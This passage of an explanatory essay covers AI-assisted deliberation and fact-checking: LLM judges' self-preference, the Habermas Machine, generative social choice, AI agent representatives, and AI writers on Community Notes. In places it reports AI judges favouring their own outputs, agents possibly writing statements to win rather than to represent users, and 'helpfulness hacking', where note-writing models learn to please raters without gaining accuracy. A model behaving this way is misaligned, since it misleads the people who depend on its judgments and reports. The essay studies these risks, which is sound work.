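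Scoring with a rubric doesn't remove self-preference either. Pombal and colleagues found that Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with detailed rubrics. Gemma judges also tended to overrate other Gemma models, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. An 11-point bonus would be enough to reverse the order of two models whose scores were closer than that.

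The bias was lower for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. For the flood ballot, "costs less than $2 million" should therefore leave less room for bias than "serves the community". But the city shouldn't drop a criterion just because it is hard to check, since residents may care most about the effect on the community. The city could let the model apply the criteria that are easy to check and have people judge the rest.

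### When a model writes the test and grades it

An official without a rubric may ask the model to write one. The model would then be scoring its own proposals against its own criteria.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied a similar combination in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language for the others and itself to translate. In one condition, an independent program scored the translations. In the other, the model that had written the texts also graded the translations. The researchers turned the scores into ranks from 1 to 3 and calculated

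Bias = rank a model gives itself − average rank the other two give it

A negative result means the model ranks itself higher than the others rank it. The averages below cover translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages the models handle less well than English.

| Model | Wrote the texts | Wrote the texts and graded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
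| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

All three models were more biased when they had both roles, and each then ranked itself first on average. But the two biases aren't simply additive. In a separate breakdown, GPT-4.1 had a bias of −0.44 when it only graded translations of texts written by people, which is larger than its bias in both roles. The measure also treats the other two models' judgments as the standard, which could be wrong.

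The bias from writing the texts can arise without favouritism in the grading. Each model tended to repeat its own patterns in the less familiar languages, even when the prompt asked for variety, and then translated those patterns better than the other models did. In the most extreme case, 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. When the researchers kept only the quarter of texts that were least alike, this bias shrank for all three models and disappeared for Claude.

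The bias was smaller in familiar languages. In a test with general requests in English, Gemini and Claude had almost no bias, while GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high. A city that works in English might therefore see a smaller effect, although writing criteria for flood proposals is a different task from writing texts to translate.

A rubric could still favour its author's proposals similarly. If a model usually includes a timetable and a list of partner organisations in its proposals, it may also list them when asked what a good proposal should contain. The resident who noticed the blocked drain by the school would then lose points for naming no partner organisations. To check for this, the official could have residents and engineers write a second rubric before they see any proposals. If the model's proposals score much higher under its own rubric than under theirs, the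 official should find out which criteria cause the difference before choosing the five for the ballot.

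## Separating proposing from judging in AI-assisted deliberation

Residents can influence a screen by writing its rubric, but they influence it more directly if it tries to predict which options each of them would choose. Researchers have built several systems that make such predictions for AI-assisted deliberation, in which software helps a group discuss a question and reach a position. Most produce statements of opinion rather than detailed plans, but the three roles are the same as for the flood ballot.

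### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced the best-known of these systems in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Its purpose is to find a statement that people with different opinions can support. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

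1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model called the generative model uses these opinions to write candidate statements for the group, for example 32 of them.
3. Another language model, the reward model, predicts how much each participant would agree with each candidate, based on that person's opinion. The system turns the predictions into a ranking for each person.
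4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the candidates that the participants will see.
5. The participants rank these candidates themselves, and the one with the best combined ranking becomes the group's draft.
6. Each participant writes a critique of the draft. The system then writes and screens a new set of statements, using the critiques, the original opinions and the draft.
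7. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the winning revision and the first draft.

The generative model generates candidate statements, the reward model and the voting rule together screen them, and the participants decide. With 32 candidates and five participants, the reward model makes 160 predictions, so no participant has to read 32 similar statements.

Steps 3 and 4 simulate an election using the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats every other one by a majority wins. If the majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, the method compares how strong they are.

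Suppose five residents consider three statements: raise the levee, buy out the lowest street, or do some of both. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Residents | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Levee | Both | Buyout |
| 2 | Buyout | Both | Levee |
| 1 | Both | Levee | Buyout |

"Both" beats the levee and the buyout by three votes to two each, so it wins even though only one resident ranks it first. If the reward model misreads that resident's opinion and swaps her top two choices, the levee wins both of its comparisons instead. If the system then shows only the winner, the residents won't see "both", which three of the five prefer to the levee, though they could still ask for it in their critiques.

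Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports that more than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations and that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, a moderate lead over the 50% that would mean no preference. The machine needed seconds, while the people acting as mediators needed several minutes. Groups were less divided after the procedure. The drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

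These groups had at most five members. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from a much larger group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the tables in groups of ten, and then combining those groups. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage, but no one has yet shown that this works in practice.

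### Training the screener on people's choices

The generator and the screener in the Habermas Machine came from the same pretrained language model. The developers trained one copy to write group statements, using statements that participants had rated highly, and another to predict preferences, using participants' rankings. The data came from 2,110 people in the UK recruited through an online platform.

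Training a reward model on participants' rankings is still quite different from asking the generator which of its statements is best. Training changes the model itself, not just its input as a new prompt would, and the rankings add information from outside the model. If the base model tends to rate polished phrasing highly but participants keep ranking such statements low, training can remove that tendency from the reward model.

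The screener also has a different task, which is to predict whether the person who wrote an opinion would like a given statement. That person can rank the statement, so the developers can measure how often the screener is wrong. They couldn't do this if the screener judged whether the statement was good, because that question has no answer key. A city usually can't measure how often verdicts on whether a levee will work are wrong, either.

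Two results suggest that the training matters. The reward model used Chinchilla, a small and dated language model, but it predicted people's rankings better than a large, newer model without that training. The developers also removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that people endorsed. However, the reward model learned to predict endorsement, so this result doesn't show that the statements were also better informed.

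The generator and screener still share some errors. Tessler and colleagues note that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If both copies misread a resident's remark about the drain by the school, the generator may leave it out and the screener may not mark the statement down for the omission. The system also has no mechanism for making the candidates diverse beyond rejecting exact duplicates.

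A false belief about the price of pumps could also survive, since participants' rankings correct it only if enough of them know the right price. The designers deliberately left the quality of information outside the system and focused on combining opinions fairly.

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. They also point out that one could build a similar machine from ordinary chatbots with suitable prompts. That would be easier for a city, but the screener would no longer be trained on participants' choices. If the same chatbot did both jobs, the proposer and the screener would differ only in their prompts.

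*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) supports the case for training a screener on human judgments. It introduces DeliberationJudge, a small model that scores summaries of public opinion. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions about topics such as tariffs and tipping, and had five language models write 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable for policy decisions. The researchers trained the judge on 3,600 of these cases and tested it on the other 900.

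DeliberationJudge's scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeliberationJudge also took about 0.03 seconds per verdict, while most of the language models took more than eight seconds. A correlation of 0.48 is still far from close agreement, perhaps partly because only one person rated each case and individual ratings vary a lot.

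The paper also reports a higher correlation of 0.70, but this comes from ranking the five models that wrote the summaries. A random ranking of five models would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. For representativeness alone, the correlation was 0.60. The 0.48 is therefore the better guide to how far a city could trust the judge's verdict on a single summary.

The researchers used DeliberationJudge to check whether summaries neglect minority opinions. They gave models 1,000 opinions on tariffs to summarize, and asked the people who wrote the opinions whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores for representation were up to 0.08 lower for people who said it did than for everyone else. That is slightly more than the 0.07 difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. Randomly chosen groups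 differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the difference. But the judge may wrongly give unusual opinions lower scores, which could account for some of the gap.

### Choosing a slate instead of one statement

A single statement can hide a disagreement. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a way to choose a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the participants. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally starts with a fixed list of candidates. In this method, every statement that somebody could write is a candidate, so an algorithm has to search for good ones. It does this with two kinds of request to a language model:

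- A generative query finds a statement for a group. Given a group S and a number r, it returns the statement that the r-th keenest member of S likes as much as possible.
- A discriminative query estimates one person's support. Given person i and statement α, it returns u_i(α), a number for how well the statement captures that person's view.

If r equals the size of the group, the generative query looks for a statement that even the least enthusiastic member can accept. If r is 1, it looks for a statement that suits one person perfectly, whatever the others think.

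Suppose 100 residents want a slate of five statements, so that each statement represents 20 people. The algorithm first prompts the model for a statement that makes the support of its 20th strongest supporter as high as possible. It then uses discriminative queries, in which the model predicts how strongly each resident would support the statement, to find the 20 strongest supporters. It assigns them to the statement, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the remaining residents until it has five statements. The model writes statements and predicts support, but it does not judge which statements belong on the slate.

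Fish and colleagues proved that if the model answers every query perfectly, this process guarantees what they call balanced justified representation. If at least 20 residents would all rate the same possible statement 6 out of 7 or higher, the process must match at least one of them with a statement that he or she rates 6 or higher. The guarantee covers statements that nobody has written yet, so a model could not meet it by leaving the buyout off the list.

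The proof starts from the first moment when the algorithm sets aside any of these 20 residents. All 20 were still available just before then, so the generative query could have found a statement that 20 people rate 6 or higher. The statement it returned was at least that good, so the resident set aside must have rated it 6 or higher.

The guarantee protects at least one person in a group of 20, and more in a larger group. If 30 residents would all rate the buyout statement 6, at most 19 of them can get a statement they rate lower, because 20 would break the guarantee. So at least 11 must get a statement they rate 6 or higher.

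Fish and colleagues then tested the method on people. They collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and produced a slate of five statements. To check that the slate also suited people who had not supplied the opinions, they surveyed 100 others and matched each with one of the statements, in equal groups. In this second group, 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This shows that the slate included a statement close to most people's own view, but not that they approved of the other four.

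They also tested the two queries separately. They report that the discriminative query accurately predicted how much people would support statements they had not yet rated, and that the generative query consistently produced statements with high agreement. Neither query was perfect, so the mathematical guarantee did not strictly apply to the slate.

### When either query makes mistakes

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the subtitle *The Next Generation*, worked out what remains of the guarantee when the model makes mistakes. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. Their analysis uses four measures of error:

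| Measure | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β | The predicted support for a statement is off by up to β | With β = 1, a true 4 may come back as a 3 or a 5 |
| γ | The statement has fewer supporters than the best one would have | With γ = 0.8, it has at least 32 supporters where 40 were possible |
| δ | Supporters like the statement less than the algorithm asked for | With δ = 1, a request for ratings of 5 also counts ratings of 4 |
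| μ | The model finds only the best of the shorter statements | With μ = 0.8 and a limit of 50 words, it matches the best statement of up to 40 words |

They added the last measure because GPT-4o, the model they used, often wrote fewer words than they allowed.

As these errors grow, the guarantee weakens in two ways. A group must be larger by a factor d to have a claim, and its members must prefer the missing statement by a wider margin, b. Suppose d is 1.5, b is 1 and each statement takes up a fifth of the word limit. The minimum group size then rises from 20 residents to 30, so a group of 20 has no guaranteed protection. A group of 30 that would rate a statement 6 has a claim only if the process has matched all of them with statements they rate below 5. Groups that were only just large enough to deserve a statement, such as 20 households on the lowest street, lose protection first.

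Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the statements and to predict who would like them. Their proof holds for any mistakes within the limits, even if the writing and prediction mistakes are not independent. But a blind spot that affects both tasks can make those mistakes larger. For example, if GPT-4o doesn't account for why someone would want to leave a flooded street, it may fail to write the buyout statement and also underestimate the support for it.

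The limits also have to hold for every person and statement the algorithm queries. A test on a sample can show that predictions are usually close, but it can't rule out a few large errors about unusual people.

The system outperformed four simpler methods on user satisfaction and proportionality. It was tested on sets of drug reviews and on a discussion of city improvements from Polis, a website where participants vote on each other's statements. Proportionality matters because a slate can mention every opinion and still mislead. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, giving each view the same space makes that one person look like half the group.

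### AI representatives that write and rank

People wrote the opinions in the systems above. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where an AI agent can write them on a person's behalf. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join a deliberation by itself, write an opinion, propose a statement for the whole group and rank all the statements. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from the agents' rankings.

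Each agent therefore both generates and screens statements. Low and colleagues expected this to be a weakness, because an agent might write a statement to win rather than to represent its user. To check, they compared the website's method with nine others in ten deliberations. In some of the other methods, a single model call wrote the statements and the agents only ranked them.

GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written none of the statements, scored the results. Acting for each agent in turn, they compared each method's statement with a baseline statement that one model call had written from all the opinions. They also rated from 1 to 5 how ready each statement was to carry out. The table gives four of the methods, with GPT's score before Claude's:

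| Method | Preferred to the baseline | Ready to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank (Habermolt's own method) | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One call writes 15 statements, agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Agents write from their own user's view, then rank | 20% / 37% | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| One call writes one specific statement | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Both judges rated Habermolt's own method as the most representative of the ten. Separating the writing from the ranking did not help, so Low and colleagues conclude that having one system do both was not the handicap they had feared.

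The comparison is weak evidence against separation in general. Habermolt's statements came from weeks of activity, during which agents could add candidates and change their rankings, while the other methods had no such period. The researchers also used one Gemini model for all the writing and ranking in those other methods, so even the designs that separated the two roles didn't test a screener whose errors differed from the writer's.

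The judges also disagreed about the single specific statement. Low and colleagues write that agents do not recognise it as theirs, which fits GPT's 26% but not Claude's 87%. The researchers first relied on GPT alone, but its verdicts depended considerably on which model had written each statement. Using two outside judges reduced that problem but didn't show what the users would have preferred.

Another experiment, a simulation, used different models for proposing and judging. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built agents to represent 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and drew on each lawmaker's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote four candidate statements of a party's position on a proposed law. Each agent wrote a one-sentence verdict on every candidate, and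 a program converted each verdict into a rating from 1 to 5. The statement with the best average rating went back to the agents for criticism, and the cycle ran for five rounds.

The thesis measured "coverage", the share of a party's internal factions whose average rating was at least 3.75. It compared the statements with the parties' own press releases on 12 laws that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. After five rounds, the statements had clearly better coverage in 47 of 62 cases. The advantage was most common among left and centre parties. It appeared in 10 of 12 cases for the Social Democrats, but in only 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party.

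However, the agents that measured coverage had also guided the revisions, so GPT-5.6 Luna had four rounds of their criticism to work with, while the press officers had none. Press releases are also meant to persuade voters and show a united party, so low coverage may be intentional. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that a higher score doesn't make a statement a more authentic party position.

As a check, the thesis replaced the agents' ratings with ratings based on the lawmakers' speeches about the same laws. The statements still had better coverage in 29 of 42 cases. But for one party, the Liberals, the result fell from nine of ten cases to three of seven.

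Gudiño-Rosero also tried removing the separate writer, so that each agent wrote a statement and all the agents rated every statement. Coverage was lower in all three parties tested, which seems to contradict the result from Habermolt. The agents may have written worse statements, since they ran on a much older model than the separate writer did. Neither experiment held the writer's ability constant while changing only who did the screening, so the effect of who screens remains unclear.

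### Whether agents built on one model are separate voters

The systems divide the work differently, and their parts have different things in common:

| System | Proposes | Screens | Decides on the text | What the parts share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Generative model | Reward model and voting rule | Participants | A base model and training data from the same group of people |
| Generative social choice, 2025 version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's predictions and an algorithm | The algorithm | The whole model |
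| Habermolt | Agents | The same agents and a voting rule | The voting rule, unless users step in | Usually the whole model |
| Lawmaker simulation | GPT-5.6 Luna | Agents on GPT-4o mini | The agents' average rating | A developer, and one model for all the agents |

In the last two systems, many agents vote. If 50 agents run on the same model, a city needs to know whether their votes are independent or repeat a single opinion.

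How independent the agents' votes are depends on how much of each vote comes from the person. An agent that ranks statements exactly as its user would is a separate voter, even if every other agent runs on the same model. An agent that has little information about its user has to rely on the model's usual answer, which the other agents share.

Agents on Habermolt often seem to give the usual answer. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, had a similarity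 of 0.747, so a mix of models may not solve the problem. However, only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views.

Shared mistakes distort a vote more than independent ones. Suppose 30 of 54 residents prefer the buyout and 24 prefer the levee. If each resident's agent has a 10% chance of voting the wrong way, about three votes move from the buyout to the levee and about two move the other way, so the buyout would usually still win. But if the model's usual answer is the levee and the agents of five buyout supporters fall back on it, the levee wins by 29 to 25, and adding more residents would not remove this bias.

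Agents may also represent some people better than others. In the lawmaker simulation, the agents' ratings of press releases correlated with the speech-based ratings at 0.68 for the Social Democrats, but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. In another experiment in the thesis, older models predicted the policy choices of Brazilian voters more accurately when the voters were younger, more liberal or more educated. In such a system, each person has one agent, but some groups' agents will cast more mistaken votes.

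Gudiño-Rosero gave the lawmaker agents one safeguard by tying each agent's position to how the lawmaker had voted on the law, so the model could not invent a different stance. Residents have no such voting record, so an agent has to work from whatever they have told it.

Habermolt instead lets users correct their agents. Its weekly email points each user to the recent action that a model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. But of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Users who made corrections often softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting".

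Before relying on the agents, a city could test them by asking a random sample of residents to rank the statements themselves, without seeing their agents' rankings, and comparing the two sets of rankings. If the agents' mistakes mostly favour the same statement, the agents' votes should not count as the residents' votes. In the Habermas Machine, such a bias would do less harm because the participants themselves vote on the statements they see. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, leaves the rating entirely to people.

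The harm poor screening can do also depends on what happens to the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for how much power an authority gives a democratic process. At level 1, the outcome only informs the authority. At level 2, it takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it, and at level 3 it is binding. The designers of the Habermas Machine describe its statements as proposals for people to discuss, which puts them at level 1. The flood vote is at level 3 because the city carries out the winner, so officials could not correct a screening mistake after the vote.

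### The objection to consensus as a target

Even a screener that perfectly predicts every resident's response needs a rule for choosing among the candidate statements. Choosing the statement with the broadest support assumes that broad support is what makes a statement good.

Zaghouani summarises several critics who object to this. Volpe argues that seeking consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is to let people reason together freely. Volpe also reads Habermas as not wanting deliberation to be organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the target, the training data and the voting rule each contain a view of what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also warn that treating politics as a technical problem removes political conflict from it.

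On the flood ballot, nearly every resident could support the statement "The city should reduce flooding in a fair and affordable way". It would probably beat a statement in favour of the buyout, which some residents strongly oppose. But the city would not learn from it whether to buy the houses, and it leaves out the main demand of the people on the lowest street. This could happen even if every prediction of support were correct.

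Habermolt's results suggest that this problem is real. Its own method produced the most representative statements, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 on how ready they were to be carried out. Low and colleagues explain that a statement close to everyone's view tends to be general, while naming a deadline or a responsible body loses some supporters.

Tessler and colleagues' account of "common ground" answers part of the objection. They use the term to mean what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, which need not be a deep personal belief. A statement can say that the group "agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and so set the agenda for a later debate or vote. They also say that such a system should not force people's opinions into a single view, and that participants remain free to criticise and reject what it writes.

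This reply works better for what the generator may write than for what the screener will select. A statement that clearly describes the disagreement can be among the 32 candidates, but participants will see it only if it wins the simulated election. If people tend to rank agreeable statements higher, the reward model will learn to predict those rankings, and the statement describing the disagreement will lose. Participants can bring the disagreement back in their critiques only if they notice that it is missing.

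A designer can instead change the target from consensus to proportional representation. Generative social choice does this by allowing opposing statements on the same slate, so the buyout's supporters and opponents can each have one. This standard also involves a choice, since a group too small to deserve a statement may get none, even if it has the most to lose from a flood.

Zaghouani proposes a system that would score each statement on its expected support, how well it covers the main groups of opinion and how well it represents minorities, and subtract points for leaving out important criticisms. Each statement would also have to list the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Participants and organisers would agree on limits to how much each criterion counts before the discussion began, and people would have to approve the final text. Zaghouani offers the design for others to test and reports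 no results.

Agreeing on the weights in advance would at least make the choice visible. Before the model writes any flood proposals, the city could ask residents whether the shortlist should contain the five proposals with the broadest support or reserve a place for the people whose homes flood most often. Residents may disagree about that too, but the screener would then apply a rule they had a chance to debate.

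## Human review of proposals written by AI

A city may have people review a model's proposals before a decision because people may notice faults that models miss, because they have the authority to decide, or for both reasons.

Suppose a retired hydrologist in the next town notices that the levee proposal relies on an old rainfall table. She can't vote on the proposal, so the city wants her review only for the mistakes she finds. The residents can vote because they will pay for the levee and live behind it, and they would keep that vote even if a model could find every mistake they could.

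These reasons call for different tests. The city can test whether people find faults by giving them proposals with known faults, as it would test a model. If a model catches more, it could take over that job. But a better model doesn't weaken the argument from authority. For that argument, the test is whether people could really have chosen otherwise, meaning that they understood the options, had time to consider them and were free to reject them all.

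### How Community Notes publishes a note

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is the main working example of humans judging what AI writes. Volunteers write short notes, with sources, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Other notes may be judged unhelpful or stay in a queue for more ratings.

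Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the calculation, which predicts how user u will rate note n:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. Here μ is the general tendency of all raters, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is high when the two match. The note's helpfulness score is i_n. The calculation attributes as much of the ratings as possible to viewpoint, so a note scores well only if it has support that viewpoint doesn't explain.

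Suppose 80 raters lean one way (f_u = 1) and 20 lean the other way (f_u = −1), and ignore μ and i_u. All 80 find note A helpful and all 20 find it unhelpful. In each group, 80% find note B helpful and the rest find it unhelpful. Both notes have an average rating of 0.8. But note A's ratings fit i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0.5, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Note B's ratings fit i_n = 0.8 and f_n = 0, so note B has the higher score.

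Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed that models should write notes alongside people, but that only people should rate them. They argue mainly that people trust the notes because of who rates them, regardless of who wrote them. The raters act much like the participants who vote in the Habermas Machine, except that the raters choose what everyone on the platform will see.

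X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, the company that runs it, so the paper is a company's account of its own system. The ratings and the scoring program are public, however.

### AI notes compared with human notes

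Two studies of the same system seem to disagree about which notes do better. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts.

| | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | AI notes rated unhelpful | Human notes rated unhelpful |
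|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Li and Bakker, one AI writer | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The share of human notes that are shown doubles between the two rows. People can write a note on any post, including posts that few raters will see, but AI writers have to choose from lists of posts on which users have asked for a note or shown some other sign of doubt. Much of the AI lead in the first row may therefore come from the choice of posts.

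The second row also has problems. Li and Bakker's AI writer could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66% of the human notes before the AI note appeared. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes only 22, and the scoring program pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. People wrote notes on only 814 of the 1,597 posts, so about half of the AI notes were on posts without a human note.

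To reduce the effect of timing, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings tied in 71% of comparisons, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%.

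The AI notes' lead over human notes also depended on the raters' politics. In a version of the analysis with three groups of raters, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a 100-point scale, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. If a rule requires support from people who usually disagree, an advantage on one side helps a note less than the average suggests.

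Among ratings that found some fault with a note, 36.6% of those for AI notes included the complaint that the post didn't need one, compared with 25.7% for human notes. R Street Institute gives examples of AI notes that were accurate but missed the joke, such as one that correctly explained where a meme character came from. A second model that checked this note's facts would have passed it. This is good evidence that people catch unneeded notes that current AI writers miss, even when the notes are accurate.

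### More notes, but few on disputed subjects

Miller and colleagues report that daily published notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and September 2026. This compares only two dates, so it can't show how many of the extra notes would have appeared without AI writers. But the R Street Institute found that people kept writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, which suggests that AI notes mostly added to human ones.

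Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the news site Indicator, which says hobbyists and researchers hold this power. By contrast, Miller and colleagues report that in June a single program, X's own Community Writer, produced 52% of published notes through several accounts. X therefore runs the system and is also its largest writer, although its notes go through the same ratings as everyone else's.

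In the same month, 42% of posts with a published note had only AI notes, while 30% had only human notes. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people were content with the AI note. People may also have given up on writing a note when they saw that an AI had already written one.

The agreement rule leaves many false claims without notes on the topics where people disagree most. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported on posts that NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had identified as spreading falsehoods about the US midterm elections. Only 13 of the posts carried a note, and 93.1% of the false claims had none.

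In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, published in Agents of Influence, Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, describes finding the same problem while running an AI writer. Writers had proposed more than a hundred notes on popular posts that repeated a false story about a candidate's hospitalisation. When she checked, only about 2% had reached helpful status. She writes that well-supported corrections often fail because people on the side they embarrass vote them down.

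A rule that blocks an accurate correction has failed as a way to find errors. It may still be working as intended as an exercise of authority, because X promised to show only what both sides accept. Before copying the rule, a city would have to decide which purpose it wants the rule to serve.

### Notes that Grok drafts and people refine

People can also help shape a draft. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, for which its model Grok writes the first version (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. A model then decides whether to revise it and which suggestions to use.

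*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, covering 10,600 posts. Both the final versions and the best versions scored significantly higher than the first drafts.

The result for the best versions is weak evidence of improvement, since the highest of several noisy scores will usually beat the first one even if nothing has improved. The result for the final versions is better evidence, but it may also be partly due to chance, because the system is most likely to replace drafts with low ratings. Some of those drafts scored low only because their first few raters happened to be harsh, and their replacements would tend to score higher even if they were no better.

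Only 1.8% of the notes achieved helpful status and reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. Each revision counts as a new note, which lowers the figure, but counting each post once could raise it to at most about 3.3%.

A shortage of raters seems to be much of the reason. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version rated the second, so each revision needed approval from a mostly new group. The posts may also have been harder or less popular, since 76.5% had no other notes.

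The model used 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of the editorial ones, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgment. About a fifth of all suggestions concerned whether the post needed a note, and De and colleagues found that these rarely led to a change. Someone who thinks the note shouldn't exist can't be satisfied by any edit and can only have an effect by rating it. This is a reason to keep a real vote even where people can already comment on every draft.

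The flood proposals could have the same limit. If the model revises the levee plan after each round of comments, residents might get a better route, a longer notice period and a lower wall. But someone who wants the money spent on drains instead isn't suggesting a way to improve the levee, so the revisions might not address that objection.

### When the ratings train the writer

The ratings that decide which notes appear can also be used to train a model to write notes. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. As in the Habermas Machine, a reward model would predict how different people would judge a draft. Training would make the writing model more likely to produce drafts with a high predicted helpfulness score.

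The danger is that anything that raises ratings gets rewarded, even if it doesn't make the note more accurate. A model could learn to write in a neutral-sounding tone and cite impressive sources for a false claim. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and warn that it could get worse as models get better at research, because raters would find the errors harder to spot.

X has already put part of this idea into practice. One of the Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok that X trained further to research and write notes, using information about what people had found helpful.

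Li and Bakker's data show how ratings can improve without any gain in accuracy. Their AI writer was not trained on ratings in this way, but raters praised its sources more often than those of human writers (58.2% against 51.2% of favourable ratings) and complained less often about bias. In unfavourable ratings, however, they called the notes incorrect about as often for the AI (24.0%) as for people (22.6%). If training rewarded only the overall rating, an AI could learn to add sources and soften its tone without making fewer errors.

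The helpful rate can't reveal this problem, because the same kind of rating would be used both to train the model and to evaluate it. In an earlier study that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But that study appeared in 2024, before X admitted AI writers. X would need professional fact-checkers to repeat the accuracy check on a random sample of recent notes, without knowing which ones a model had written.

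Li and colleagues also worry that notes will converge on one bland, inoffensive style, much as a search for consensus can favour vague statements. They suggest rewarding models for trying new approaches as well as for high predicted scores.

### Models now filter notes before people see them

In the 2025 design, only people rate notes. That is still true of the public ratings, but models now screen many AI notes before any rater sees them. Miller and colleagues describe how the Community Writer does this:

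1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a published note, and the program drops most of the others.
2. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts and write drafts, unless they conclude that no note is needed or that they lack good sources.
3. A small scoring model picks each writer's best draft.
4. Further models, called rejectors, look for drafts that are unlikely to reach helpful status.
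5. The program submits the surviving notes to human raters.
6. Another model watches the ratings arrive and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

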